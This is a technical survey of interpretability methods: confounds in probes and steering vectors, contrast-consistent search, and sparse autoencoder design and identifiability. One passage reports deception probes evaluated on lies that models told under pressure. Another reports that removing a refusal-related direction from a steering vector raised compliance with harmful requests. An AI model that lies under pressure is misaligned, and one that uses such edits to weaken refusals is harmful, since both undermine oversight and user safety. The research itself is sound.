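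Matched pairs cancel what their members share, but they keep everything that changes along with the concept, including the particular version of the concept that the pairs express. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, using deception probes for Gemma 2 9B. Like Bajwa and Poesio, they varied only whether the system prompt asked for honesty or deception. They also dropped the last five tokens of each factual statement so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement was true.

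Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompt pairs, layers, facts and choices of token. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes detected deception, and the layer explained 2.7%. On a set of lies that models told under pressure, a probe trained on the generic honest–deceptive pair did worse than guessing, ranking a lie above an honest answer only 37% of the time. A pair written about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 70%, though that figure is probably somewhat high because they picked the best pair for each test set after seeing the scores. Holding the statement fixed within each pair still left open which kind of deception the probe would detect.

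Another remedy is to balance the sets. If formal texts make up the same share of the French and English sets, formality has the same average in both and drops out of d. But the researcher has to know about formality and label it, and any property that nobody thought of stays in d. Some combinations may also be impossible to collect, such as the model's correct answers to a kind of question it always gets wrong.

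Perfect balance is less important for a classifier than for the difference in means, d. If half the texts are French, half are formal, and the two properties have correlation r, then d contains r times the formality vector. A classifier can discount formality, as in the French example in Section 2. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject. They gradually increased the correlation between positive sentiment and scientific subjects in the training data. Their probes tracked each concept about as well at a correlation of 0.5 as at lower correlations, but got worse above that. At a correlation of 1, nothing in the data distinguishes the two concepts.

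A researcher who already has a direction n̂ for the nuisance can instead project it out:

d′ = d − (d·n̂)n̂

Projecting out the nuisance direction works cleanly only if the two features' vectors are perpendicular. Let French add (1, 0) and formality add (0.6, 0.8), the vectors from the cat and happy example in Section 1. The confounded direction is (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4), and projecting out formality leaves (0.64, −0.48). If this vector is used as a probe, formality doesn't affect its output. But it equals the French vector minus 0.6 times the formality vector, so steering with it would make a text more French and less formal. The nuisance direction also comes from a contrast, so if its formal examples were more often French than its informal ones, projecting it out removes some French too.

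Finally, a researcher can compute the direction from one template (a fixed wording or format) and test it on others. A direction that mostly encodes the first template's wording will fail this test. The test cannot rule out confounds that occur in every template, and there are several possible confounds of this kind for directions meant to capture truth or correctness.

### Contrast-consistent search

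Labels for truth record what people believe, which may differ from what a model has learned. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find a truth direction without labels, called contrast-consistent search. They put each question to the model twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations x⁺ and x⁻. They subtract the average of each group so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves matter less. They then train a linear probe p, whose output should be the probability that an answer is true, to minimise

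(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to 1. The second is small if one of them is close to 0, which rules out giving every answer a probability of ½. Burns and colleagues hoped that few properties other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for every yes-or-no property of a question, there is a probe with zero contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss. For example, let h(q) be 1 if question q mentions an animal and 0 otherwise, and let x⁺ and x⁻ be the question paired with the answers "yes" and "no". A probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) makes both the consistency and confidence terms zero, whatever the true answers are. The theorem shows only that such probes exist, and which one training finds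 depends on what the network represents most prominently.

Farquhar and colleagues then gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They ended each prompt with a distractor word, either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted the added word perfectly. Principal component analysis and a standard clustering method also found the added word.

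In a more realistic version, the prompt stated that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. All the unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion, although Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may instead detect only whether the answer repeats Alice's word. In a third experiment, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. For companies, nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes then matched her wrong answers, while the other two methods mostly gave the right ones.

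Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all these experiments. Labels help distinguish the concept from a randomly planted word because the word does not predict them, but they cannot distinguish it from a property that predicts them too.

### When "correct" coincides with one label

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe such a case. They asked language models whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct always answered "entailment", so it was right that "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", but wrong on all 4,957 contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Alice".

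To repair this, Yuan and Vlachos computed a steering vector from the average activation on items the model got right minus the average on items it got wrong. But all the right answers were on entailments and all the wrong ones on contradictions, so the contrast could not separate good reasoning from the difference between the two labels. (Going by this formula, adding the vector should favour "entailment". In the experiments it favoured "contradiction", so the published formula may have its sign reversed.)

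When the researchers applied the vector only to contradictions, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. They then applied it to 500 entailments, a test they call cross-rule transfer. A vector that had improved the model's reasoning should have left these answers unchanged. Instead, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times. A vector from principal component analysis lowered accuracy almost as much, to 44.2%. Testing on new templates for contradictions would not have revealed this shift toward answering "contradiction", because that would have been the right answer there too.

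Two further experiments support the explanation that the vector simply promotes a word. In the first, the vector had its full effect when added only at the token where the model gives its answer, and no effect when added only while the model wrote out its reasoning. In the second, Yuan and Vlachos replaced the vector with a constant added to the model's score for the label, and chose the constant to match the vector's effect. On three other reasoning benchmarks, this gave exactly the same accuracy as steering.

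Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixes the contradictions without ruining the entailments. But in their table, accuracy on the original benchmark is 100% at strengths from 0.25 to 1 and falls to 68% only at 1.5. They chose 1.5 for the audit, so a weaker strength might have passed it.

### The answer-basin hypothesis

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that a similar confound affects directions for correctness, safety and social bias in question answering generally. A model can reach the same answer through many different texts, such as different worked solutions to a sum. They call all the texts that lead to one answer its basin, and the total probability of those texts under the model the basin's mass. In a competent model, the correct answer's basin usually has the most mass. Contrasting correct with wrong answers therefore also contrasts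 more probable answers with less probable ones, and they hypothesize that the resulting direction tracks this difference in mass.

To separate the two, they trained one probe to prefer correct answers on questions where the correct answer had more mass than the wrong one, and another on questions where it had less. They tested both probes on the same new questions, using four models and three datasets, and compared them with a baseline that chose the answer with the highest average probability per token. In all twelve combinations, the first probe beat the baseline and the second did worse than the baseline, even though both had learned from accurate labels.

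They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more massive one as the positive example. On a set of school science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5 7B still picked the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline and 79% for a probe trained on answer pairs without this restriction.

Steering followed the same pattern. Yu and colleagues computed one vector per dataset from correct minus wrong answers and added it to the activations of Gemma 3 4B. The vector gave the larger increase in probability to whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong.

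These experiments are strong evidence that mass matters, but they don't settle what the directions represent. A model that gives most of its mass to a wrong answer may, in effect, treat that answer as true. A direction for "what the model treats as true" would then reverse in the same way, and many researchers would call that a truth direction. The bias and safety datasets leave the question open because their tasks also involve choosing the right answer, so mass again reflects the model's judgement. A clearer test would use cases where a model gives an answer it has reason to treat as false, such as when a prompt tells it to lie.

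The paper's subtitle, "We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts", is also broader than its experiments, which cover question answering, mostly with a fixed list of answers. This confound does not arise for a direction for French derived from ordinary texts, because those texts involve no choice between answers.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Even if a researcher removed every confound and the vector steered the model exactly as intended, the steering would not show that the network represents the concept along that vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, derive this from the fact that later computation ignores some directions.

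For a small steering strength α, the change in the model's output scores is approximately αJv. Here v is the steering vector and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output score changes with each entry of the activation. If some vector v₀ has no effect on the output, then Jv₀ = 0, and

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

So v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same effect as v, which gives infinitely many vectors with different directions. For example, if later layers depend only on the first two of three neurons, then (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) steer identically, although the angle between them is 79°.

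The derivation needs a direction that later layers ignore. Such a direction may not exist, because J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, far more rows than an activation has entries. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice most directions matter very little. As evidence, they report that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 prompts varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activations cannot span more than 200 dimensions, whatever the network does. Later layers may also use dimensions along which activations vary little, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that these dimensions are ignored.

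Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the claim more directly by steering Llama and a smaller Qwen model toward five traits, such as formality and politeness. They added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector, then used classifiers to score the trait in the resulting text. The scores differed from those of the original vector by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, which is negligible by convention. But in a test with new prompts of the original kind, the difference was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

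They also compared the difference in means with the first principal component. The two vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but their trait scores differed by at most 0.26 standard deviations. The two sentiment vectors were the furthest apart, at 123°, and their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. If those two worked equally well, at most 48% of each vector's length lay along the direction that affected sentiment. A small difference in scores can also mean that neither vector had much effect.

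The model's output scores, a stricter measure than the trait classifiers, did change. For formality in Llama, steering shifted the next-token scores by a distance of 119, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length shifted them by a further 64. In Qwen the corresponding distances were 44 and 41. The perpendicular vectors therefore affected later layers, but the classifiers did not detect most of the change. This supports a weaker conclusion than the derivation does. Many vectors have about the same effect on a given trait, so a test of that trait cannot identify one of them as the network's own.

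Venkatesh and Kurapath object to the claim about meaning, but they do not conclude that steering fails. Someone who only wants politer text can use any vector that produces it. This holds for the outputs and prompts that the user has tested, but J differs from prompt to prompt, so two vectors that have the same effect on one set of prompts may have different effects on another. It also holds only for steering. If a monitoring system used (1, 0, 5) from the small example as a probe, its reading would depend mostly on a neuron that later layers ignore.

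Confounds are different because later layers respond to them. The vector that promoted the word "contradiction" had a misleading label, and it also failed in practice when "entailment" was the right answer.

### Taking a vector apart

If a contrast direction is a mixture, separating its parts might help. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, do this with a small sparse autoencoder. They pair each activation from the positive set with the most similar one from the negative set and take the difference. They then train the autoencoder to reconstruct these thousands of differences from 16 directions, using about four for each difference. To find out what each direction does, they steer a model with it and have a language model describe the change. They use further language-model judges to filter out directions that are irrelevant, inconsistent or redundant.

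In Qwen2.5 7B, the difference in means between medical research questions (the positive set) and general instructions (the negative set) pushed answers toward a mixture of topics, including immune signalling, scientific studies and fuel consumption in heavy traffic. The separate directions corresponded to cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. To measure purity, Hiramatsu and colleagues compared descriptions of a vector's effect across 128 instructions. The average similarity was 0.21 for the difference in means and 0.33 for the separate directions. The separate directions also scored higher on average in six of the other seven combinations of dataset, model and layer. Some of this gain came from filtering out poor candidates, since the same filter also improved randomly chosen differences.

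Their other contrast was between unsafe and safe answers. The parts of the unsafe vector included directions for describing a request as illegal or declining to give details, perhaps because the unsafe answers followed requests that a model would normally refuse. They projected one such direction out of the vector and measured how far each model complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. At layer 13 of Qwen, compliance was 0.057 with the original vector and 0.352 with the edited one. In the other three cases it rose by 0.07 or less. The decomposition can therefore reveal an unexpected confound and help to remove it, but the benefit varies widely.

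A contrast direction does not determine what its parts are. Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors. Its directions were about equally consistent but had different meanings. For the unsafe contrast at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the autoencoder gave directions for disruption, grooming, hacking and explosives, while singular value decomposition gave only one usable direction, for the word "online". The autoencoder's directions also depend on its random starting values, the sample of texts and the number of directions allowed. Larger dictionaries have the same problem.

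## How a feature dictionary is learned

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a large sample of a network's activations. It learns a list of directions and approximately rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Unlike computing a contrast direction, this does not require researchers to choose a concept first and collect labeled inputs with and without it. They find out what the directions correspond to, if anything, only after training.

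Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of feature vectors. A researcher sees only the sum and has to infer each feature's direction and strength. This is impossible in general when there are more features than neurons, because many combinations of strengths give the same activation even when the directions are known. It can become possible if few features are present on each input, because most of those combinations use too many features and can be ruled out.

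### From an activation to a code and back

Let x be an activation with d entries, and let n be the number of latents, which is usually much larger than d. Each latent i has an encoder vector eᵢ, a number bᵢ called its bias, and a decoder direction uᵢ of length 1. The autoencoder processes an activation in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a reading for each latent, rᵢ = eᵢ·x + bᵢ.
2. An activation function turns each reading into the latent's value, fᵢ. The simplest choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so fᵢ = max(0, rᵢ). The list (f₁, f₂, …, fₙ) is the sparse code.
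3. The decoder adds up the directions of the latents that fire, each multiplied by its value, to get the reconstruction x̂ = c + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + fₙuₙ. The vector c is the same for every input.

Training adjusts every eᵢ, bᵢ and uᵢ, and also c, to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the size of the code. The researcher sets its weight, λ. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a high λ gives a sparser code but loses information, while a low λ gives a better reconstruction but a code that is harder to interpret.

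The decoder directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by rescaling. Halving every value in the code and doubling every decoder vector would halve the penalty but leave the reconstruction unchanged. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the lengths vary and multiplies each fᵢ in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

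Neither good reconstruction nor extreme sparsity is enough to make a dictionary informative. With 2d latents, two for each neuron (one for positive values and one for negative), an autoencoder can reconstruct every activation perfectly but reveal nothing beyond the neurons themselves. The sparsity penalty discourages this solution because it needs about d active latents for each activation. At the other extreme, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that with unlimited latents and only one active at a time, the directions could cover the space so densely that one always matches the activation. Researchers hope that between these extremes, the description with the lowest loss uses the network's own features, but the loss doesn't measure meaning or how later layers use the activation.

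### Three directions in a plane

The three directions at 120° to one another from Section 1 show how the encoder and decoder work together. Let u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), with encoder vectors equal to the decoder directions and no biases:

| Activation | Readings | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2u₁ = (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
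| u₁ + u₂ = (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |

The dictionary reconstructs a single feature exactly. When two features are present, the right latents fire but at half the correct strength, so the reconstruction is half the size of the activation. This happens because u₁ and u₂ have a dot product of −½, so each feature lowers the other's reading by half its own strength. Doubling the encoder vectors would fix the second row, but the dictionary would then reconstruct a single feature at twice its size.

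The same dictionary directions would reconstruct u₁ + u₂ perfectly with the code (1, 1, 0), so the error comes from the encoder. Finding that code requires comparing the latents with one another, but this encoder computes each one separately in a single step. Slower methods search for the best code for each activation, and Lamsiyah and colleagues describe recent work that uses such a search to narrow the gap.

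*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason besides speed to prefer the simple encoder. A powerful search might find features in the activations that the network itself cannot access. The encoder resembles the network's own multilayer perceptrons, so it should be about as good as they are at separating overlapping features. This argument is plausible, but it rests on the similarity in design, and Shi and colleagues note that later work repeated it without testing it.

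Directions overlap much less in a large space than in a plane. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.016, positive or negative. One extra feature at strength 1 therefore barely changes another feature's reading, but 100 of them would typically change it by about 0.16. The encoder works well only if few features are active at once, even in a large space.

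### Shrinkage, and rules for which latents fire

The L1 penalty depends on how large the latents' values are as well as on how many latents fire. Suppose an activation contains one feature, with strength s, and the dictionary has the right direction for it. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With s = 1 and λ = 1, the latent's value is ½, even though a value of 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly with the same single latent. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of latents' values. By the same formula, the latent for a feature weaker than λ/2 never fires.

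Interference often gives a latent a small positive reading when its feature is absent. An autoencoder with a ReLU can remove these false readings with a negative bias, but the bias lowers the correct readings by the same amount. Most later designs therefore separate the choice of which latents fire from the estimate of how strongly they fire.

The table compares the rules on two tokens and three latents. Before any rule is applied, the readings are (2.0, 0.9, 0.3) for token A and (0.4, 0.2, −0.1) for token B.

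| Rule | Code for token A | Code for token B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2.0, 0.9, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.2, 0) |
| ReLU with a further bias of −0.5 | (1.5, 0.4, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | (2.0, 0.9, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| TopK, one latent per token | (2.0, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0) |
| BatchTopK, one latent per token on average | (2.0, 0.9, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues propose the gated autoencoder, which uses one computation to decide whether a latent fires and another to set its value. The L1 penalty applies only to the first. Gated autoencoders typically needed about half as many active latents as the original design to reconstruct equally well. Shi and colleagues attribute most of this gain to better directions and only a small part to correcting the shrunken values. In a blind comparison by human raters, neither design's latents were clearly easier to interpret.

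JumpReLU achieves a similar effect more simply. It leaves a reading unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θᵢ, which training sets separately for each latent, and otherwise replaces it with zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) also replaced the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, λ times the number of active latents, which does not cause shrinkage. Training relies on gradual changes in the loss, but for any one activation, moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing and occasionally switches a latent on or off. The average loss over many activations does change gradually, and *Jumping Ahead* estimates its slope from the readings that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations better than gated ones with the same number of active latents, and at least as well as TopK.

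TopK drops the penalty. Gao and colleagues keep the k largest readings for each activation and set the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. They also reduced the number of dead latents, which stop firing during training and then cannot improve. Up to 90% of latents died in their experiments without countermeasures. They started training with each encoder vector equal to its decoder direction, and they added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million.

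A fixed k gives every token the same number of active latents, regardless of its complexity. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the B × k largest readings across a batch of B activations. On the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small, some activations then used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, they replace the batch rule with one threshold for all latents, so that a token's code does not depend on the other tokens in its batch. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models they tested. On Gemma 2 2B it also outperformed JumpReLU in reconstruction, but in most settings JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions, so lower reconstruction error does not guarantee that a dictionary preserves the information the model uses.

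### Changing what the autoencoder reconstructs

Any limit on the number of active latents favors merging a general concept with a specific one. A comma is always a punctuation mark, so one latent that combines the "punctuation" and "comma" vectors can replace two separate latents on commas. The general latent may then stop activating on commas (absorption) or be replaced by several more specific latents (splitting).

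Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, discourage this with nested dictionaries, named after Russian dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of sizes, for example the first 2,000, the first 8,000 and all 32,000. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every size:

L = ‖x − x̂₂₀₀₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₈₀₀₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₃₂₀₀₀‖²

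Here x̂₂₀₀₀ is the reconstruction from the first 2,000 latents alone. If a punctuation latent in that group stopped firing on commas, this smallest reconstruction would get worse because it cannot use the specialised comma latent. On Gemma 2 2B, a measure of absorption fell from 0.49 to 0.05 with the same number of active latents, but the dictionary explained about two percentage points less of the variation in the activations. The researchers impose the order from general to specific, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that this order does not ensure that separate training runs find the same latents.

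Another weakness of reconstruction error is that it weights a direction by how much activations vary along it, whether or not later layers use it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary autoencoder had 593 latents clustered around one direction of high variance. Yet replacing the activation's component along this direction with values from other inputs, at every token after the first, barely changed the model's output. When Braun and colleagues trained an autoencoder to preserve the model's output and later activations, it had two latents in the same cluster.

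Transcoders depart further from the original design. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the network, but not how a layer turns one activation into the next. A transcoder takes the input of a multilayer perceptron and learns to predict its output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use transcoders to trace how one latent affects another. The direct contribution of latent i in an early layer to the reading of latent j in a later one is

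fᵢ × (uᵢ·eⱼ)

The value fᵢ depends on the input, but the dot product depends only on the learned weights, so it is the same for every input. An ordinary autoencoder does not allow this separation, because the path between its latents runs through the perceptron's non-linear computation. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to link latents to words, multiplying the encoder vector of one latent in GPT-2 Small by the vector for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggested that the latent responds to Polish and similar surnames before anyone had looked at a text on which it fired.

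These connections belong to the transcoder, so they describe the original network only as well as the transcoder imitates it. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as faithful as sparse autoencoders for a given sparsity on three small models, but Google DeepMind's researchers found them worse on six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Uneven tuning, which both groups mention as a possible problem, may explain the disagreement.

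### From image patches to language models

Sparse dictionaries were in use before researchers applied them to neural networks. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned one from small patches of photographs of natural scenes. Most of its elements were short edges at particular positions and angles, similar to the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to, although the method did not specify edges in advance. This precedent is encouraging for interpretability because the dictionary recovered a structure that scientists had already found by other means.

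Anthropic's 2022 report on superposition described three ways to get readable units from a network: train models without superposition, learn a dictionary for an ordinary model, or combine the two. The company's researchers explored all three, and Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to explain why they gave up on the first. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition.

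*Towards Monosemanticity* turned to sparse autoencoders, as Cunningham and colleagues did independently in the same year. It studied a one-layer transformer whose perceptron had 512 neurons. The researchers collected 8 billion activations from it and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, concentrating on one with 4,096. They judged that training longer, on more data, made the latents sharper and easier to interpret. To revive dead latents, they periodically reset those latents' encoder vectors to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

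It was unclear whether the method would work on a model people actually used. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, using activations from the residual stream at the middle layer. They trained three dictionaries:

| Latents | Share that were dead | Latents still in use (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
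| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages. Some, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, also responded to pictures, although the dictionaries were trained on text alone. Such latents are less likely to be merely tracking particular words.

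The unexplained variance can matter a good deal. Weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, it predicted only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, but that measure compares the damage with the effect of setting the whole activation to zero, which is so destructive that even poor dictionaries score well.

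Later public releases have covered more models and layers instead of using ever larger dictionaries. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five Gemma 3 models, with up to about a million latents per dictionary. It combines several of the designs above, using JumpReLU in nested dictionaries and a penalty that pulls the number of active latents towards a chosen target. It also includes transcoders for every layer, and crosscoders, which are dictionaries whose latents span several layers. The Google DeepMind team nevertheless wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, covers every layer of seven models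 with TopK dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 latents.

The researcher sets the number of latents before training, and many latents in a large dictionary probably overlap in meaning, so none of these sizes is a count of a network's features.

### Finding a concept in a finished dictionary

The latents in a trained dictionary have numbers but no names. *Qwen-Scope* describes two ways to connect them to concepts. In one, a language model reads texts on which a latent fires strongly and writes a short description of the latent. In the other, researchers choose a concept, run examples with and without it through the encoder, and look for the latents whose average values differ most between the two sets. Deng and colleagues found their language latents in a similar way. When a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the Qwen team ranked the latents by their values on that answer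 and found a strongly active one for Chinese. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text.

With a feature dictionary, comparing positive and negative sets selects an existing direction instead of constructing a new one. In the confounded example from Section 3, the difference in means was the French vector plus half the formality vector. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for French and another for formality, each with a value of 1 when its concept is present. On the same texts, the average difference is 1 for the French latent and 0.5 for the formality latent, so the French latent ranks first. Its direction does not include the formality vector.

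With a strong enough confound, the wrong latent could still rank first. The dictionary must also contain a suitable latent, which is unlikely if its training texts included little French. If French and formality usually occurred together in those texts, a single latent for "formal French" might have given a lower training loss than two separate latents.

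## Whether a dictionary finds the network's own features

A dictionary with a single latent for "formal French" can reconstruct a set of activations about as well as one with separate latents for "formal" and "French". If the network represents the two properties separately, only the second dictionary has found the network's features, but a researcher cannot identify which dictionary has done so from low reconstruction error alone.

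Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, describe a general version of the problem, in which a researcher observes the distribution of activations and looks for concepts that could have produced it. The concepts are identifiable if every explanation that fits the data and the assumptions gives the same concepts, apart from harmless changes such as reordering them.

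Without sparsity, a network's concept directions can't be identified from its activations even in a very simple case. Suppose a network represents two concepts along perpendicular directions, and their strengths are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The activations form a round cloud, and rotating both directions by 30° gives a different pair of concepts that would produce the same cloud, so more data can't show which pair the network uses. Suppose instead that each concept is absent from most inputs and has a positive strength on the rest. Most non-zero activations then lie on one of two rays from the origin, and only directions along those rays can describe each of these activations with a single latent.

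### When there is only one answer

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a uniqueness theorem for the linear representation hypothesis. They assume that the network has M features and that every activation is a sum of at most K feature vectors, with non-negative strengths. The theorem also requires one condition on the feature directions and one on the data.

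The directions have to be sufficiently distinct, and it is not enough that no two of them coincide. If two different codes with K active features gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2K directions that adds up to zero. Peng and colleagues therefore require that

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every code v with at most 2K non-zero entries. Here the columns of A are the feature directions and γ is a fixed positive number. The cat and happy example from Section 1 shows what can go wrong. "Cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). If the dictionary also contains the direction (0, 1), the activation (1.6, 0.8) is cat plus happy, but it is also 1.6 times cat plus 0.8 times the third direction. Both codes are exact and both use two latents.

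The data have to be varied. For every set of K features, there must be inputs that combine those features in many different proportions.

If all these conditions hold, a dictionary with M latents and at most K active at once can reproduce every activation only if it consists of the network's own features. Any dictionary that reproduces every activation needs at least K active latents on some input, and one with fewer than M latents in total needs at least 2K. Peng and colleagues explain the result with a game about vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But they would then need two words instead of one, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own.

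The theorem does not cover dictionaries with more than M latents. Some of these can also be exact, such as a dictionary that contains merged latents as well as the correct ones.

### Why language models may not meet the conditions

Nobody knows M or K for a language model, and no dictionary is exact. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

Some of what a network represents may not be sparse. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) discusses latents for Gemma 2 that fire on 10–50% of tokens and come in pairs with opposite directions. It shows that these pairs arise because a latent's value cannot be negative, so a quantity that is usually present and varies above and below its typical value needs one latent for each side. Counting latents would therefore count that quantity twice.

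The condition on the directions is impossible to check in full, because a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 32 active has more than 10⁹⁹ possible sets of active latents. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) check only the combinations that occur in the data. They prove that if the condition holds for those combinations, the codes are nearly unique for data with those combinations, and they report that dictionaries learned in practice approximately satisfy it.

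Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, two encoders using the same dictionary can reconstruct activations equally well while switching on different latents, as in the example with (1.6, 0.8). They therefore call an autoencoder identifiable only if separate training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and nearly the same codes. This is a weaker requirement than finding the network's features, since every run could make the same mistake, but if two runs disagree, at least one is wrong. Nelson and colleagues' own design, which allows negative values among other changes, was more stable than a standard TopK autoencoder and reconstructed activations better.

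The condition on the data is probably the least realistic for language, because many concepts are special cases of others. Every labrador is a dog, for example, so no text contains the specific concept without the general one.

### How sparsity causes absorption and splitting

Suppose a network has a feature for words that start with S, with direction a, and a feature for the word "snake", with direction b. The two directions are perpendicular and each feature has strength 1 when present. A dictionary could contain a and b. It could also contain a and a merged direction halfway between them, (a + b)/√2:

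| Token | Values with a and b | Sum of values | Values with a and the merged latent | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "snake" | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

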